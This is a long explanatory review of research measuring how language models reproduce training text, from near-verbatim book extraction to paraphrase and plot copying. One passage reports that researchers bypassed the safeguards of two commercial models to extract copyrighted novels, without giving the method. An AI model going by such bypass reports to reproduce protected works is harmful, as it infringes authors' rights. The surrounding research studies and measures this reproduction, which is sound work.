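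Both studies look for blocks of identical words instead. A program finds the longest run of words that the two texts share, then repeats the search in the text before and after that run until it finds no more matches. Llama's copy of Harry Potter was so exact that Cooper and colleagues could compute the 99.2% similarity mentioned earlier directly from these blocks. The commercial models departed from the original more often, so Ahmed and colleagues needed a rule for deciding when a broken-up passage still counts as near-verbatim.

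### Merging and filtering

In August and September 2025, researchers tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model a short passage from a book's opening and then only asked it to continue, so any later text from the book came from the model. They bypassed the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, while Gemini and Grok complied without a bypass.

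Before comparing the texts, they put both in lower case and standardized the quotation marks, dashes and ellipses. They left other punctuation attached to the words, so "hill," and "hill" count as different words, and one missing comma splits a passage into two blocks. The scoring then has four steps.

1. Find the blocks of identical words with the search described above. It keeps the blocks in the same order in both texts and uses each part of the book at most once.
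2. Merge neighbouring blocks that are at most 2 words apart, then drop every block of fewer than 20 words.
3. Merge the remaining neighbours that are at most 10 words apart, then drop every block of fewer than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of identical words that remain by the number of words in the book.

Merging also depends on alignment. Let b be the number of unmatched words between two blocks in the book, and o the number between the same blocks in the output. The program merges them if

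max(b, o) ≤ G and |b − o| ≤ A

with G = 2 and A = 1 in step 2, and G = 10 and A = 3 in step 3. The limit on the difference helps to keep the program from joining unrelated passages. The final score is

near-verbatim recall = identical words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

Words in the gaps between matching blocks never count toward the score, even after the blocks are merged. In one passage from *Frankenstein*, the final block covers 150 words of the book but adds only 141 to the score.

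Because of the thresholds, a few more mismatched words between two matching blocks can reduce a passage's score to zero. Suppose an output contains blocks of 60 and 50 words from the book, separated in both texts by 5 words that don't match. Step 2 leaves the blocks separate, since 5 is more than 2, and keeps both, since each has at least 20 words. Step 3 merges them into a block of 110 words, which is long enough to count. If 12 words separated the blocks instead, step 3 would not merge them, neither would reach 100 words, and the passage would score zero, although the model reproduced the same 110 words.

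Small omissions can have the same effect. If the model writes the 60 words, leaves out the next four and continues with the 50, then b is 4 and o is 0. The difference exceeds 3, so the program doesn't merge the blocks and drops both. If the model had instead replaced ten words between the blocks with ten others, all 110 words would have counted. The 20-word filter can exclude even more matching text. If ten blocks of 19 words each are separated by three changed words, about 88% of the passage is identical to the book, but the score is zero because step 2 removes every block before step 3 can merge any. With two changed words between the blocks instead of three, all 190 words count.

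These are extreme cases, and they hardly affect the count for a long, faithful copy. They matter most when a model reproduces a book in patches, because small differences in wording then decide whether a patch counts in full or not at all.

### What the commercial models reproduced

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the main results were as follows.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Cost of the run |
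|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

An appendix to the same paper lists somewhat lower values of 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9% for these runs. Both sets show that three of the models could reproduce most of the novel.

The table's figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized. Each figure comes from a single run, and Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model, looking for those that produced the most text. They tuned Gemini's settings on this book, and other settings gave higher recall on some other books. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mostly reflects where it stopped. A more laborious procedure that restarted at each chapter recovered more text from the same model.

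Harry Potter was also an unusually favourable case. The researchers mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, but 34 of the 45 runs in their appendix still recovered 10% of the book or less. Most of the exceptions came from Claude, which reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Even a low percentage of a long novel can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

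Recall divides the number of matched words by the length of the book, so it does not depend on how much else the model wrote. For *The Hobbit*, the appendix reports a recall of 5.2% for Gemini and 7.2% for Grok, which makes Grok look slightly worse. But Gemini wrote only 5,721 words, of which 86% counted as matches, while Grok wrote 130,369, of which 5% did, so a reader would have had to search for Tolkien's text in Grok's output but not in Gemini's. A publisher worried about lost sales might care more about recall, while a user who wants to know whether a given page is safe to publish would need the share of the output that matches.

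Gemini wrote 16,979 words in its attempt at Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. The search for identical blocks found some matches, but all were too short to pass the filters, so the recall was zero. Ahmed and colleagues regard such matches as coincidence, which is plausible for a model continuing the opening of a thriller in the same style. A few might still be fragments of memorized text, but a measure based on length cannot distinguish them from coincidental matches.

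### Misses accepted on purpose

The score misses some copying. Since the blocks must come in the same order in both texts, a model that writes chapter five before chapter four gets credit for only one of the two. The other chapter adds to the paper's counts of both missing and additional text, although the model reproduced it. A passage that the model repeats counts only once. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* contains long stretches of repeated text, so its recall of 97.5% doesn't mean that the output was a clean copy of the book. Because the program filters between its two rounds of merging, it also discards some passages that it would have rejoined if it had filtered later.

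Ahmed and colleagues chose this knowingly. They tried several settings and took the strictest combination that still kept passages broken up only by punctuation, though they judged that shorter minimum lengths and a wider gap would also have been reasonable. They also tested allowing a merge only if the words in the gap were within a small edit distance of the original, but left this condition out because it made no substantive difference.

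The criteria are strict because the developers have not disclosed their training data. Saying that a passage was extracted from a model implies that it was in the training data, and here the only evidence for that is the output. Each block therefore has to be long enough to be convincing evidence by itself, and 100 words is well over twice the usual 50 tokens. Missed passages lower the reported figure, so GPT-4.1's 4.0% is only a lower bound, but a false match would lead to a false claim about what a company trained on.

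The paper offers less direct evidence about false alarms than the open-weight study does. As a control, the researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after the four models' training data ended. As they expected, the attempt to reproduce it failed at the opening, so there was no long output to score. They could have tested the score better by having the models write tens of thousands of words in the style of a book they had never seen, and then counting the blocks. That test would probably have found few or no blocks, because 100 identical words, in runs of at least 20 or in shorter runs no more than two words apart, are very unlikely to occur by coincidence.

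### A five-word minimum

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuning study, makes the opposite trade-off. It pools five-word matches and reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some novels, which looks similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recall on *Harry Potter*. Cooper, who worked on both block-based studies, objected that the paper didn't give the lengths of the matches, and the current version includes them. In the table below, "other authors" means the researchers fine-tuned a model on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested it on books by other people, while "same author" means they fine-tuned and tested it on different books by one writer.

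| Test books | Average coverage | From runs of 5–9 words | 10–19 | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other authors | 48.5% | 76.6% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Three quarters or more of the covered words lie in runs of fewer than ten. Runs of 50 words or more make up 5.6% of the covered words. Since 48.5% of a typical book by another author is covered, that is under 3% of the book. Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as proof that the coverage does not come from short generic matches, but for the average book the table suggests that it does.

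The case is much stronger for some books. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, covered 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and 68.9% of the whole book lay in runs of more than 50 words, which chance cannot produce. For *Twilight*, the figures were 85.9% and 43.6%. But Cooper also counted 24 book-model combinations with 20–51% coverage in which no single output shared a run of more than 20 words with the excerpt it was meant to expand. The headline score mixes books that a model plainly memorized with books for which the evidence is mostly short phrases.

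The difference also affects whether the output could substitute for the book. Near-verbatim recall comes from one continuous output in the book's order, whereas according to Cooper a reader would need the book itself to put the pooled fragments together. Cost weakens both results as evidence of lost sales, since nobody would pay $120 for a copy of Harry Potter with gaps from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to avoid buying the paperback. That argument is weaker for Gemini, whose incomplete copy cost $2.44.

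### Newer models

All four companies have released newer models since these tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application by late November 2025, but the extraction procedure still worked on some of the four systems on December 9.

*StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, tested later models in a different way. It compared stories by five models with the human stories used to create the prompts, making about 10,000 comparisons per model. A pair counted as near-verbatim if it had at least 5% overlap in eight-word sequences, at least four different sequences in common, and an unbroken shared run of at least 30 tokens. The rates were 0.07% for GPT-5.4 and for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 0.13% for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.32% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are shares of stories, not of a book's words, and the models were writing new stories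 from prompts rather than trying to reproduce a known text. A model that has memorized whole novels could therefore still score close to zero.

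## Separating memorized text from common phrasing

A minimum length rules out most coincidences, but some long matches are text that any fluent model would complete. If a training document counts from 1 to 200, a model given the first hundred numbers will write the second hundred whether or not it saw that document. The same problem arises with refund notices and the polite closing lines of letters. To find out how much of a match comes from memorization, a tester needs a baseline estimate of how often the same match would occur without it. Cooper criticized the fine-tuning study partly because it had no such baseline. Running the same procedure on books the models had never seen would have shown how many five-word runs match without memorization.

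### Training with and without the passage

The most direct baseline is a similar model that never saw the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training document x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. The score is the average accuracy of models trained on a document minus that of models not trained on it. If the first group gets 80% of the document's tokens right and the second gets 75%, the score is only 0.05, because the document was easy to predict. If the second group gets 20%, the score is 0.60.

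One pair of models is not enough, because random differences between training runs obscure the effect of a single document. Training a separate set of models for every document would cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not, so the same 400 could be used to score every document. However, these models had only 112 million parameters. Llama 3.1 70B is more than 600 times larger, and nobody is likely to train hundreds of copies of it for a test.

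In the news collection, an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. An article about new stock options, which came from a series where little but the company, dates and prices changed, scored 0.036, since the models could learn its wording from the other articles. Among the about 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). In completion tests, by contrast, more copies lead to more memorization.

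Each model is trained on a random quarter of the collection. If a document has ten other copies, the chance that a model's quarter contains none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so nearly all the models trained without the document are still trained on its text. A poem copied on a thousand websites would score close to zero even if every model could reproduce it. A low score can therefore mean that the text was predictable or that all the models had memorized it.

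### Text written after training

A cheaper baseline uses one model and compares its training text with similar text that it cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues, in the study that tested OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, turn this comparison into a formal rule. They calculate the probability that the model gives a candidate passage, do the same for N control passages from after the training, and compute

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

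The candidate counts as memorized only if p is no larger than a false-alarm rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls, the lowest rate the test can guarantee is 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%. The test doesn't require a list of stock phrases, because anything that makes text easy to predict also raises the controls' scores.

OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced ten times as many 10-token continuations as 50-token ones. But after the researchers set the false-alarm rate at about 0.1% and subtracted it, 2.64% of the 50-token continuations counted as memorized, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

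For each of four books in Llama's training data, the threshold was the probability of the most probable passage in a later book by the same author. Quotations from older works were removed first, because *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, compared with 10⁻³ in the earlier book study. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone with 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% of it word for word. The test found almost no memorized text in *Killer Instinct*, one of the four books.

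The result depends on how closely the controls match the tested text. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester would have to compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with new mysteries by other writers, which match less closely.

### The prior-aware ratio

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a baseline that needs neither new models nor new text. Their measure, Prior-Aware Memorization, tests whether a continuation is tied to its own prompt. The model has memorized continuation s of prompt p if

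P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with s, and P(s) is its average probability of writing s after other prompts. The researchers estimate P(s) by prompting the model with 5,000 random passages from the training data. In their example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that placeholder name is common in many contexts, so P(s) is high and the ratio of P(s | p) to P(s) is low.

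They set m at 1% for names of four tokens and at 0.01% for continuations of 50 tokens. To set n, they wrote a list of easily predicted texts, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", split each in half and averaged the ratios. The cut-off therefore depends on which phrases they chose and doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. As a check, they trained small models on Wikipedia text with and without each of 50 passages. The correlation between their ratio and the counterfactual score was 0.71.

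Tiwari and colleagues found that in the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The 90% figure is for four-token names. They conclude that these sequences are statistically common and that earlier work was wrong to call them memorized. They also tested 1,000 sequences from the SATML challenge, a 2023 contest in extracting training data. About 40% failed the second condition, although each occurs only once in the Pile.

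These percentages don't mean that more than half of the exact matches in other studies were false, because the first condition is much looser than requiring an exact match from greedy decoding. A 50-token passage can meet it even if the model would write that passage only once in 10,000 attempts. The evidence on long passages is also thin, since only 4 to 29 of the 50-token sequences met both conditions across the OPT models and cut-offs tested.

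The ratio can also be high for templated text that the model has not memorized. For example, a model is very likely to write "101, 102, 103" after "98, 99, 100" and very unlikely to write it after a random passage. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that their measure could separate boilerplate from copyright infringement, but in their examples a refund policy is among the high-scoring texts and a scene from a novel is among the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what that use would require.

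Some of the printed scores are hard to reconcile with the formula. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", which names a Watergate lawyer, has a score of 3.0. If the name had met the 1% minimum, the model would write it after roughly one in 300 random passages, which is hard to believe. Either the model would rarely produce some of the listed names even after the right prompt, or the scores are not the plain ratio. The study gives good reason to distrust matches of a few tokens, but its 55–90% figure is not a sound basis for correcting other published rates.

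### Two uses of compression

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. For a text y, the score is

compression ratio = tokens in y / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output y

and a ratio above 1 counts as memorization. If four tokens of prompt produce a twenty-token quotation, the prompt is too short to spell out the quotation, so the model's weights must supply the rest. To find short prompts, a program starts with five random tokens and changes them until the model outputs the text. After a success it tries one token fewer, and after a failure five more. The program can miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the reported one.

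The researchers compressed almost half of a set of famous quotations with Pythia 1.4B, but none of 100 random strings and no sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model was trained. Famous quotations would score low on counterfactual memorization because they have many copies, but they are the clearest positive cases under this test.

The test can also uncover text that a developer has tried to remove. The researchers taught a small model facts about invented authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could no longer complete any of the targeted answers exactly, but short prompts still recovered a considerable share of them.

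Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that "count from 1 to 1000" gives a very high ratio without memorization, and they exclude such cases because they mainly care about creative works. Cooper and colleagues found a harder case. Using Llama 2 13B, they compressed one of Schwarzschild's examples, Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". They also compressed a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. Llama may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but a ratio above 1 doesn't prove it. Testers would also have to compress similar unseen sentences and set the threshold above their ratios.

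*Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that models memorize training text more easily when it is repetitive, and therefore compressible. The researchers measured memorization as the edit distance between a model's 50-token continuation and the original, and repetitiveness as entropy, which is low when a few tokens make up most of a text. The correlation between the two was only about 0.6 for single passages, but it rose above 0.9 in several model families when they pooled all passages with the same edit distance and calculated one entropy per group. The passages that OLMo 2 7B reproduced perfectly together contained only about a thousand different tokens.

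Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this finding cannot show whether a model memorized a particular passage. Low entropy also went with a small edit distance on test questions written after OLMo 2's training (a correlation of 0.965), so the link alone is not evidence of memorization. But the fitted line started lower and rose more steeply for these questions than for the training data. The researchers use the line's starting point to judge whether a whole collection was in a model's training data, and they were right in eight of ten cases. Group size may also contribute to the link, because few passages have a low edit distance and a small sample tends to contain fewer different tokens than a large one.

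### Sorting the exact matches

Another approach accepts every exact match and then sorts the matches by likely cause. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, took all the passages of the Pile from which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They sorted them by these rules:

- Recited: the continuation has at least six copies in the training data. Many of these texts are software licences, religious texts and standard web-page code.
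- Reconstructed: the passage repeats a short pattern or counts up in regular steps.
- Recollected: everything else.

Recited passages made up most of the matches at every model size. The recollected share grew fastest, from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Larger models therefore seem to retain more text that they saw only a few times, which could threaten privacy. But much of the recollected prose was again legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that it consists of versions of common texts with slight differences in translation or numbering. A count of exact copies would treat these versions as rare.

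In *Guess or Recall?* (AAAI 2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether these classes match differences inside the model. They trained small image-recognition networks to identify a passage's class from the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it processes the next. They assumed that classes with different mechanisms should have different-looking weights. They judged each classification scheme by the F1 score of its worst class, which combines false alarms and misses (100% is perfect).

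The scheme from Prashanth and colleagues, with a fourth class for text the model had not memorized, scored 64.7%. The best of the 54 schemes scored 89.0% with three classes:

- Not memorized: the model does not complete the passage exactly.
- Guess: the passage follows a template, or its second half overlaps heavily with its first (a ROUGE score of at least 0.5).
- Recall: all other exact completions.

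Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but the new scheme still does better after correcting for this. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a perfect classifier scores 100%, the new scheme scores 83.6% and the old one about 53%. The overlap rule adds little, since a three-class scheme with only the template rule scored 87.7%.

The networks often misclassified recollected passages, and Dentan and colleagues infer that memorization after a few exposures may be an illusion, which is a stronger conclusion than their experiment supports. Recollected passages resembled others in their attention patterns, but the model still reproduced 32 tokens of each. The experiment also covered only Pythia models, and the networks were given only attention weights, which are one part of how a model works.

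### Is a common sequence still a reproduction?

An output identical to a passage in the training data is a verbatim match, however common the passage is. A baseline affects only what we can infer from the match about the model's weights. A passage may be common because many people write it independently, like "thank you for your time", or because people copied one original, like a software licence. A model can produce the first kind from its general command of English, but it can hardly produce a page of the second without having memorized it.

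The measures treat these cases differently. The table shows the results expected from each measure's definition when a model completes a text perfectly, because none of the studies ran all three measures on the same passages.

| Text | Counterfactual score | Prior-aware ratio | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | low | near the cut-off, which such phrases set | may exceed 1 |
| Numbers in sequence | low | high | above 1 |
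| Much-copied licence or poem | low | high | above 1 |
| Private detail in one document | high | high | depends on its length |

For copyright, the third row matters most. Prashanth and colleagues note that the relevant passages may be highly duplicated, such as much-quoted parts of a popular book. A developer who excluded all common text before reporting a rate would leave out the passages that models reproduce most readily. Excluding stock phrases is more defensible, since no author can claim them. Music has the same problem with widely shared material.

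Privacy testers care more about the last row. A model that names Leon Jaworski after "special prosecutor" reveals nothing private. Tiwari and colleagues argue that common personal information may allow plausible deniability, because the model could have produced it without seeing that person's record. This argument works for a name alone but not for a name next to a diagnosis, because the pairing can be private even when each part is common. Prashanth and colleagues recommend that privacy work concentrate on recollected text. Dentan and colleagues doubt that category, and a tester who agreed with them could miss the most harmful cases.

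Researchers who study how models generalize have reason to keep the number sequences, because they show a model applying a pattern to text it may never have seen. The cause of a match also matters to developers who want to prevent it. If a detail occurs in only one document, deleting that document from the training data, or training the model to forget it, should work. Tiwari and colleagues point out that this will largely fail if the model can produce the same words from what it learned in thousands of similar texts.

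## Text copied in substance but not in words: embeddings, model judges and expert readers

The tests described so far depend on a work's own words, so they miss a paraphrase like Version C of the *Moby-Dick* sentence. But taking someone's idea without credit is plagiarism even if the wording is new, and copyright in a novel can cover its plot and characters. To find this kind of copying, researchers compare embeddings, use a second language model as a judge, or ask people who know the field.

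### Searching with embeddings

PAN, a long-running series of contests in plagiarism detection and related tasks, offers a worked example. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, had three language models paraphrase paragraphs from one scientific paper and put them into another on a similar subject. Contestants had to find these paragraphs and match each with its source. The organisers' own embedding program cut both papers into paragraphs and turned each paragraph into a vector. For every paragraph p of the suspect paper, it then looked for the closest paragraph q in the source:

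score(p) = largest value of cosine(p, q) over all q in the source

If the score exceeded a threshold, the program reported p as a copy of q. The organisers set the threshold at the value that worked best on training examples with known answers.

With the best embedding network, this program found 83% of the copied text, averaged over cases, but only 45% of what it reported was copied. A program from the 2012 contest, which looks for overlapping word sequences, found 5% of the copied text. On an older collection, the 2012 program scored better overall. It found 24% of the copied text, against 42% for the embedding program, but 93% of its reports were right, against 44%. The older collection contains copied sentences and fragments of sentences, so whole paragraphs were the wrong unit to compare.

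The length of the passages compared matters in newer tests too. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which language models merged two to four papers into a new one, and contestants had to find the originals among 100,000 papers. The winning team combined word search with embeddings and found 85% of the sources within its first ten results. It searched with one sentence at a time, which worked better than any longer span. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on the same task with a single embedding network, which found 52% of the sources in the first ten results when searching with the whole document and 73% when searching sentence by sentence. One vector for a whole paper blends all its subjects, so a borrowed passage hardly changes it. Real plagiarism may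 be harder to trace than these figures suggest, because the organisers kept only generated papers that still had recoverable traces of their sources.

The hardest choice is the threshold above which an output counts as a copy. Embeddings and string measures give similar results for near-verbatim copies, which in *Retracing the Past* (2025) had cosine similarities of 96.4% to 99.7% with the original training text. At lower similarities, the two kinds of measure diverge. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) scored a million outputs of OLMo 13B by both embeddings and edit distance. The scores matched poorly, and edit distance consistently gave longer texts lower similarity.

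A threshold in this middle range can produce numbers that are hard to interpret. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method for suppressing memorized text in Pythia 2.8B. At a weak setting, exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs with a cosine above 0.8 and no exact match rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Part of that rise may come from outputs that used to match exactly and now differ by one word. The researchers warn that their score cannot distinguish leaked training text from legitimate similarity.

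### Same subject, different source

Two people who write independently about the same subject will produce texts with similar embeddings. Guo and colleagues tested how often this causes a false alarm, using 6,791 pairs of papers from the 2025 contest data, of which 4,777 contained copied material and 2,014 did not. The pairs without copying are hard to classify because the contest organisers had matched papers by the similarity of their embeddings.

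| Method | Copied pairs detected | Innocent pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | 95.0% | 66.0% |
| Overlap of character sequences | 96.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 100% | 99.8–100% |
| Predictive gain from the source | 97.0% | 20.4% |

Simple string overlap did better than embeddings on this test, although a similar program had found almost nothing in the contest. The contest required programs to find the exact location of each copied passage, whereas this test required only a judgment of whether a pair contained any copying. Technical terms and formulas that remain after paraphrasing may be enough for that judgment.

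A single summary score can mislead, as the judge's row shows. Llama labeled nearly every pair a copy, but because 70% of the pairs were copies, it still got an F1 score of 0.83, almost the same as the embedding method's 0.85. Only the column for innocent pairs shows that it could barely tell them from copies.

The last row is Guo and colleagues' own method, which measures how much easier a text becomes to predict when a model can read the suspected source first:

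gain = log P(text | source) − log P(text)

The researchers divide this by the length of the text. The second term removes whatever is easy to predict anyway, much as the prior-aware ratio does for memorized continuations. A shared subject can still raise the gain. On 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event, the average gain flagged 62.9%, and three word-based scores flagged between 30% and 71%. A version calibrated on the whole distribution of gains flagged only two pairs (0.125%). Nobody had checked whether the articles borrowed from each other, so some of the flagged pairs may have involved real copying. The test did not include embeddings.

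Short texts can cause the same error. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) compared a multilingual model's outputs with 965 training documents and inspected the ones with high string similarity. It attributed the scores of four texts of about 75 words to a shared topic. An Estonian medical text with a raised score had appeared in the training data several times.

The opposite error is a low score for a text that copies another work's structure. Suppose a model takes the plot of a country-house murder, clue by clue, and moves it to a space station. A search would compare paragraphs about airlocks with paragraphs about libraries, and might find no pair that reaches the threshold. A tester has to compare the events themselves to detect this kind of copying.

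### Ideas, events and characters

Lee, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, sorted copying by GPT-2 models into three types:

- Verbatim plagiarism repeats the source's words exactly.
- Paraphrase plagiarism substitutes synonyms, reorders words, or translates the text into another language and back.
- Idea plagiarism keeps the core content but condenses or expands it.

One study's program searched the training data for the ten documents closest in vocabulary to each output, then aligned similar passages. To label a match as a paraphrase, it also required that a paraphrase-detection network classify it as one and that names, dates and numbers agree. In a hand check, all its verbatim labels were correct, as were 88% of its paraphrase labels and 62% of its labels for copied ideas. On two test collections, it found only 41% and 30% of the cases of copied ideas.

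Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 texts from each model. With a common sampling rule, 0.65% of the original GPT-2's texts plagiarized its training data verbatim, 0.32% paraphrased it and 0.38% reused its ideas. A version fine-tuned on patents copied none of the original training data word for word, but paraphrased it in 1.71% of its texts and reused its ideas in 1.61%. A version fine-tuned on Covid-19 papers repeated those papers verbatim in 0.46% of its texts and paraphrased them in 5.48%. An exact-match test would have found no copying by the patent model and missed most of the copying attributed to the Covid model.

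The Covid figure is probably too high, though. One of the study's examples of paraphrase is a sentence saying that heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk of severe Covid-19, which many papers could state independently. The researchers did not run the detector on new papers by human authors, which would have shown how often it flags facts that are commonly repeated in a field.

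In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured both literal and non-literal copying of fiction by the same models. To test literal copying, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 novels and counted its continuation as a copy if it scored above 0.8 on ROUGE-L against the novel's next 50 words. They also tried an embedding-based score for literal copying but left it out because it correlated so closely with ROUGE-L.

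One test of non-literal copying used 118 novels with published study guides. GPT-4 extracted about twenty key events from each guide's plot summary. The researchers gave the model being tested the opening of a story based on one of these events and asked it to write an original story. A smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, checked which of the events appeared in the result. A story counted as event copying if the overlap passed a threshold of five events, and as character copying if it passed three names, not counting names in the prompt.

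| Model | Literal | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with a block on exact copying | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The third row shows the effect of a rule that rejects any next token that would complete a word sequence from the protected books. The rule nearly eliminated literal copying, but the model reused plots and characters as often as before. A developer who reported only the first column could therefore claim a 94% reduction in copying. OpenAI's models also rank differently depending on the measure, with GPT-4 Turbo copying fewer words than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events.

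Comparisons across the columns are less reliable, because the literal and non-literal tests used different books and prompts. The event counts also contain errors. When people checked a sample, 68% of the events that Flan-T5-XL reported were in the story, and it had found 87% of the events that were there. Chen and colleagues also did not subtract a baseline from novels outside the models' training data, so some overlap may come from plot turns that any writer would choose after the same opening. These models and the GPT-2 versions are several generations old, so their rates are outdated, but the effect of the block should hold for any filter that checks only wording.

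Later studies have also found non-literal copying harder to detect with other methods. *ISACL* (2025), which tries to predict copying from a model's internal states, was less accurate for copied events and characters than for copied text. In *Hubble* (2025), researchers planted one of two paraphrases of a sentence in a model's training data, then checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. Models began to favor the planted version after as few as four copies. Because the two paraphrases mean the same thing, this test detects memorized wording but cannot show whether the model also learned the idea from that source.

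*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) uses a model judge instead of event counts. GPT-5-nano compares two texts on six features: style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scenes and fictional world. It also assesses four reasons why a similarity might be lawful, such as parody. For each feature, it answers several narrower questions, combines the answers using fixed weights, and picks one of five scores from 0 to 1.

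Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned a small Llama model on translated passages of Dutch literature from before 1900, and similarity rose on all six features. Training the model to forget some of the passages then lowered the scores, but traces of the style remained. The model's stories already resembled the books in style before fine-tuning, so a raw score from this judge needs a baseline too. Part of the rise may come from the prompts, because the original model received abstract scenarios, whereas the fine-tuned one received questions from its training set, which mention characters and events from the passage.

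The researchers tested the judge on only 50 pairs that they wrote themselves, five for each of the ten evaluators. They accepted an evaluator fully if at least four of its five scores (80%) were close to the expected value. They say legal experts still need to establish how the scores relate to infringement.

### Thirteen experts told to expect copying

Experts can recognise a method under a new name, but they may need a reason to look for it. Experts in an earlier study by Si and colleagues rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than those written by people. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told their experts to assume plagiarism and search for the source.

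The 13 experts worked on language technology at five universities and two industrial labs, and 69% were doctoral students or recent graduates. Gupta and Pruthi recruited them through professional networks. They used Si and colleagues' code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate five proposals on each of twelve topics the experts knew well, and the experts judged three per topic. Gupta and Pruthi added 14 documents that earlier projects had presented as good examples, ten of them papers by a system called The AI Scientist, for a total of 50.

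The experts scored each document from 1 to 5:

- 5: the method matches one or two earlier papers point by point.
- 4: a significant part of the method mixes two or three earlier works.
- 3: the method resembles some existing ones, without an exact correspondence.
- 2: there is very slight resemblance to existing papers.
- 1: the proposal is completely original.

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the supposed sources' authors to check. In the final count, 18 of the 50 documents (36%) scored 4 or 5, and source authors had confirmed 12 of these (24% of the 50). One confirmed copy was a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. It described the same technique as an existing paper but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

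The published scores also show that the experts were wrong in a third of the cases that were checked. Source authors reviewed 18 documents that had first received a 4 or 5, and six of those ended with a 2 or 3. If the six unchecked accusations failed at the same rate, about 32% of the documents would count as copied. Source authors may also be quick to see their own work in a proposal. A larger problem is that the experts did not examine proposals written by people with the same suspicion, so there is no control and nobody knows whether 24% is high.

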